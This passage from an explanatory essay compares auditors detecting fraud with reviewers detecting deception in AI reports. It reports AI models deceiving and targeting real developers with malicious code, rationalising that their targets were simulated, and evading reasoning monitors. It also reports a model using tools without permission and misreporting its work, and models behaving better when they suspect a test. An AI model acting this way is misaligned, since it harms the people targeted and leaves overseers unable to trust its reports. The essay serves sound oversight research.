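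Luck also played a part. Demir was looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. If he had chosen another project, the maintainer might have faced two friendly strangers without any warning. AISI accepts that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its own security team noticed the agent only through unusual network traffic, not by reading what it wrote.

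One success is too little evidence to judge how often such checks work, but it shows that even an elaborate and persistent deception can fail if it concerns something people can test. In the terms of the worked example, the agent had put a persuasive falsehood in a report that was easy to check.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies were closer to moves in a game. Its written reasoning contains evidence for and against this. In one passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed this.

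In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The researchers also rewrote the summary of events they gave the model, making clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model also never made the opposite mistake of arguing on bad grounds that its targets were real. An honest but confused reasoner would probably make both mistakes at least sometimes.

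Anthropic found a similar bias when it examined other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during the company's own tests. In July it said the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the record.

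This biased reasoning is hard to place in any one of the four categories. It repeatedly favours whatever allows the task to continue, so it isn't random. It could be a systematic error that training accidentally rewarded, although Anthropic found no single cause and no sign that the behaviour grew more common during training. It could also be partly deliberate, since analyses of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

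Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of its own incidents. Whatever its origin, the false reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. They may have improved through training, or they may have recognised the replay as a test. These figures count attacks rather than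 lies, so they do not update the covert-action rates from 2025.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

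According to Rai's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

Jain's quoted remarks don't show whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. An inaccurate account of finished work could be strategic deception, or it could be an overstatement of the kind coding agents produce without planning to deceive. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping short, and Jain described how hard it is to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits.

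That improvement could change which false reports users receive. A user may notice unfinished work when they try to use it. But if an agent completes the task by unauthorised means and omits them from its report, the result works and the user has no reason to investigate.

Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to build later versions on the same underlying model, with further training that rewards the right behaviour. In this case, a check before release caught the problem. But the new version was more capable and less honest about its work than the one before it, so users can't assume that each new model will be more truthful.

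### Do models lie where nobody can check?

The best evidence that models act covertly more or less often depending on whether they think they are being tested is an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning. Because the researchers directly changed the models' thoughts about testing, they could show that these thoughts affected the rate of covert actions. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer to its developers than it is.

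This is a crude form of placement, however, because the model distinguishes between tests and real work. The worked example assumes more precise placement, in which a system recognises the few reports in a real batch that nobody can verify and lies in those. The overall rates cannot show whether this happens because they pool many different situations.

Mythos 5 also adjusted its answers to its audience. When Anthropic questioned it about possible harm, it was more willing to admit the harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. A simple account of where a model would lie predicts the opposite, with more lies where nobody is looking. The model may have been more candid in private because an admission in front of an observer might have consequences. But Anthropic found the answers inconsistent in general, so the difference may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

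The attempt on the maintainer provides little evidence that the agent carefully chose where to deceive. It chose its target because it thought the program would help with its task, and it argued its case on a public page where any programmer could test the code. It also contacted developers privately, where no bystander could have warned them, but the published accounts don't show that it chose private messages for that reason.

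Errors can also accumulate in hard-to-check work without the model deliberately putting them there, as coding agents' overstatements suggest. If an auditor found that most of a system's falsehoods were in reports nobody could verify, that pattern alone would not prove deception.

In a direct test, researchers would ask a model to write 1,000 similar reports and tell it, for a random half, that an expert will verify them. They would then verify all 1,000. Suppose they found 5 false reports in the half the model was told would be verified and 15 in the other half. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 25, and because the researchers chose the halves at random, the difficulty of the reports could not explain it. This avoids much of the labelling problem, because the researchers would not have to decide whether any particular falsehood was a lie.

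Even then, the model might have worked harder on the reports it expected an expert to read, as people do. The researchers could separate carelessness from deception by checking whether the false reports mostly favour the same conclusion, as lies told for a purpose tend to. They would also need to keep the model from guessing that both halves were part of a test.

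## Error and fraud in financial audits

Financial auditors have long had to distinguish carelessness from deception in people. A company's accounts may be wrong because a clerk mistyped a figure or because a manager invented a sale. The outside accountant who audits the accounts has time to verify only a small part of them. The profession therefore has rules for both kinds of misstatement and a good deal of data on fraud.

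### Samples and materiality

An auditor usually tests a company's payments by drawing a sample and comparing each recorded payment in it with evidence such as the invoice and bank statement. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, describe two ways this test can miss an error. The sample may be unrepresentative (sampling risk), or the auditor may carry out the test badly and overlook a faulty item in the sample (non-sampling risk).

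Auditors look for material misstatements, meaning ones large enough to influence the decisions of somebody who relies on the accounts, rather than for every mistake. One rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5 per cent of net income, or at 0.5 per cent of total revenue or total assets. Materiality resembles the stake in the example of the 1,000 reports, since both concern what happens when someone acts on the error. But Caster and colleagues cite a simulation in which errors that were immaterial even when added together substantially changed some measures of profitability.

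### A sample that finds the typing errors and misses the fake payment

Suppose this company makes 20,000 payments in a year, worth $40 million in total. Clerks have made mistakes in 2 per cent of them, averaging $100 each. A manager has also recorded one fake payment of $300,000, which went to a business he secretly owns. The fake payment is material, while the 400 clerical errors add up to only $40,000.

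An auditor draws 150 payments at random. The sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one clerical error, and on average it includes three. The auditor can therefore estimate that roughly 2 per cent of payments contain a mistake and that the total error is too small to matter. But the chance that the sample includes the fake payment is 150/20,000, or 0.75 per cent, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the theft.

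Auditors know this, so they often select payments by value. In one method, they count through the $40 million and pick the payment containing every 266,667th dollar, which again gives 150 selections. Any payment larger than $266,667 is certain to be in the sample. A manager who expects this could split the theft into thirty payments of $10,000. He could also mislead people without making any entry, for example by leaving a $300,000 debt out of the accounts. The table gives the chance that the sample includes any part of what he is hiding.

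| What the manager hides | 150 payments chosen at random | 150 selections by value |
|---|---|---|
| One fake payment of $300,000 | 0.75% | 100% |
| Thirty fake payments of $10,000 | 20% | 68% |
| A debt of $300,000 left out of the accounts | 0% | 0% |

The auditor may not recognise a fake payment even if it is in the sample. Suppose the manager has forged an invoice for each fake payment and the auditor spots one forgery in five. By selecting payments by value, the auditor would then catch the manager about 20 per cent of the time, whether there was one fake payment or thirty.

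An office could sample AI reports in a similar way, in proportion to what is at stake in each. In the 1,000-report example, the 50 hard-to-check reports would then get just over half of the checks, compared with 5 per cent in an ordinary random sample. Those reports would still be hard to judge. And a reviewer who verifies every sentence can miss a fact the system left out, just as no sample of recorded entries can contain the missing debt. To find the debt, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the accounts, such as a supplier's own records.

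### The international standard on fraud

ISA 240 is the international standard on what auditors must do about fraud. The current revision, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), is by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. It takes effect for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which for calendar-year companies means the 2027 accounts, though the IAASB encourages countries to consider adopting it earlier.

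The standard distinguishes fraud from error only by whether the act behind the misstatement was intentional. It defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". Intention is hard to establish here too. The IAASB accepts that auditors find it difficult to determine whether fraud or error caused a misstatement in an area that involves judgement, such as an estimate of unpaid bills.

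According to the standard, auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. Fraudsters may forge documents, deliberately fail to record transactions or lie to the auditor. Collusion can make false evidence persuasive because several people support it. Managers are harder to catch than other employees because they can often alter the records or override controls. The IAASB gives no figures, so its standard supports a selection factor above one but doesn't indicate how large the factor is.

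The standard therefore requires auditors to maintain professional scepticism. They must investigate when people in the company give inconsistent answers or a document may not be authentic, and they must not design their tests to favour evidence that supports management. According to an IAASB fact sheet, the revision removes wording that could have weakened this scepticism. It also requires auditors to consider, before finishing the audit, whether they have enough evidence about the risks of fraud.

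The standard also requires auditors to vary what they test, when and how thoroughly, in ways that are somewhat unpredictable. Auditors normally concentrate on the accounts they consider most likely to be wrong. The dissertation *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can exploit this by misstating the accounts that auditors are less likely to examine. This is the placement problem again, and unpredictable checks are the remedy, as in inspection games. For example, an auditor might visit a warehouse unannounced or test an account that would normally be considered too small to check.

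Auditors must run certain tests for managers overriding controls, no matter how low they consider the risk. They test journal entries, which accountants make directly in the company's ledger, and always include some from the end of the reporting period. They also need evidence that the list of entries they choose from is complete, because a manager could otherwise leave false entries off it. Finally, they look for bias in management's estimates and ask whether unusual transactions had a business purpose.

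The IAASB ordinarily treats any fraud by senior management as material, whatever the amount, because such fraud raises doubts about the integrity of the people responsible for the company's controls. Auditors who find a misstatement due to fraud must also reconsider evidence they had already accepted. An office that catches an AI system in a lie has a similar reason to reopen earlier reports, whereas a random error is mainly evidence about the error rate.

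### Do auditors miss more fraud than error?

No study seems to directly compare how often auditors catch errors with how often they catch fraud. Caster and colleagues reviewed two decades of research on accounting errors and found that it did not separate accidental errors from deliberate ones. They think this is mostly because auditors report very few frauds and may struggle to judge whether an error was intentional.

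Auditors do find large misstatements. Caster and colleagues cite an analysis of nine studies, covering more than 1,500 audits, in which the average corrections reduced earnings and assets by two to eight times the threshold for materiality. If the mistakes had been random and auditors had caught them all, upward and downward corrections should have roughly cancelled out. The mistakes may have tended to make the companies look better, or the auditors may have looked harder for overstatements.

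Detection can also be uneven when nobody is hiding anything. In several studies, researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in the amounts customers owed. Asking the customers to confirm the amounts exposed more of the overstatements, probably because customers are quicker to object to a bill that is too high than to one that is too low.

The closest comparison of error and intent measures how much effort people put into checking. *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?* (Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson, 2014) reports an interactive experiment in which participants played a role like an auditor's. They put more resources into checking when the risk of misreporting rose, but adjusted less when the risk came from another person's deliberate choices than when the same risk had an unintentional source. If working auditors react the same way, they will respond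 too weakly when deliberate misreporting becomes more common. The experiment doesn't show how many more frauds than errors they would miss.

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* describes another experiment, in which experienced auditors looked for deception in what chief executives had said in earnings conference calls. They were less accurate about companies that had committed fraud than about companies that had not, unless the researchers told them that signs of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts) in a person's speech can help to expose deception. One of the researchers told the University of Illinois News Bureau that audit students who got the same advice still did no better than chance.

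The researchers think very experienced auditors subconsciously avoid false accusations, because suspecting a client can hurt an auditor's reputation and brings "quite limited rewards". People who review AI output could easily develop the same habit after hundreds of sound reports. But the advice about speech may not help them, because an AI system's false text can show no sign of discomfort.

Fraudsters may also choose methods that look like mistakes. In the conference paper *Error or Fraud?*, 58 corporate managers preferred to commit fraud by leaving things out, such as expenses. The American Accounting Association's summary of research on such omissions describes a mismatch between managers' strategies and auditors' judgements, and advises auditors to be more sceptical of omissions that look accidental. Covert actions by AI models can also be omissions.

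Auditors may not respond differently even when they have evidence that a misstatement was intentional. In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003), 78 state auditors decided whether a misstatement in a sample was isolated or a sign of more in the rest of the accounts. They expected more misstatements more often when the one in the sample was systematic, but whether it was intentional generally made no difference. Intent matters because someone who makes false entries deliberately chooses where to put them, so finding one calls for a targeted search for others.

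### How detected frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest Report to the Nations from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Fraud examiners investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External audits found only 2 per cent. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time before anyone detected the fraud was 12 months.

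The 2 per cent figure is the auditors' share of detected frauds, not the chance that an audit will detect a given fraud. It may also understate how well auditors do their job. Under the rule of 5 per cent of net income, the typical loss of $104,000 is material only if the company earns less than about $2.1 million a year, so auditors of larger companies are not trying to find frauds of that size. And when a tip exposes a fraud before the audit, the auditors get no credit for it, though they might have found it themselves.

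Falsified accounts are closer to what auditors look for. They appeared in only 6 per cent of cases, but the median loss was $1 million and the median case lasted 24 months, long enough to span two annual audits. So some large misstatements probably get past auditors who are looking for them.

Other figures partly support the IAASB's account of what makes fraud hard to detect. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees, which fits the view that people with power over the records are harder to catch. Collusion is also supposed to help concealment, but frauds by three or more people lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds by one person. Perhaps accomplices help to hide a fraud but also make it more likely that someone will talk.

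The survey, like the database of invented court citations, includes only detected cases, and ACFE acknowledges that its data do not cover all fraud. Undetected frauds may well last longer and have fewer witnesses. If so, tips would expose less than 43 per cent of a more complete set. The survey also excludes accidental errors, so it can't provide a selection factor.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

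Auditors can look for people who have a reason to cheat. The IAASB describes fraud as involving an incentive or pressure, a perceived opportunity and a rationalisation for the act. These conditions often last for months, so somebody may notice, for example, that a manager is living beyond his means. An AI system's reason to mislead may last only as long as one task, so reviewers would have to look for pressure in the task itself, such as an instruction the system can't carry out or a statement it must print before it may stop.

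Fraudsters also risk punishment. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68 per cent of the perpetrators, and 54 per cent of the cases went to law enforcement. The IAASB expects the likelihood of punishment to deter some people, but it may not deter an AI system that is indifferent to what happens after its task. Such a system may, however, lack the usual motive for fraud, since 90 per cent of the cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and an AI system has no obvious use for stolen stock, for example.

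The lack of witnesses is probably the most serious difference. An AI system that writes a report alone has no colleague who might become suspicious. Theft can also leave evidence that someone finds later, such as missing stock or an unpaid supplier, but a false sentence may leave no trace outside the report. Outsiders sometimes notice, as the student did with Mythos 5's malicious code, but anyone could read that code.

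Human fraudsters' behaviour can also reveal them. ACFE reports that 84 per cent showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but the investigators already knew who was guilty, and the figure doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way. A reviewer of AI output often lacks even this evidence and has only the text to go on.

A reviewer can rerun the task that led an AI system to make a false statement, whereas an auditor cannot rerun a manager's decision to commit fraud. The reviewer can restore the original instructions and files, run the task fifty times, and then change one detail, such as whether anyone will verify the result. This can show whether the false statement was a one-off and what makes it more likely. It works only if the office has kept everything the system received and can still use the same version of the model. The system may also recognise the rerun as a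 test, so runs without false statements don't prove that the original one was an accident.

AI records can also be more complete than a company's books. The missing debt did not appear in the accounts, but an agent's log can show what the agent left out of its report. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could hide things as a manager can by altering the books. Even a perfect log shows only what the system read and did, so it could not establish what a ship is carrying.

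An employer who catches one fraudster learns little about the rest of the staff, but thousands of offices may use copies of the same AI model. If one office catches the model in a lie and tells the others, they have reason to recheck their own reports on similar tasks. Until someone catches it, the same lie may recur in every office, and a review by another copy of the model may not expose it.
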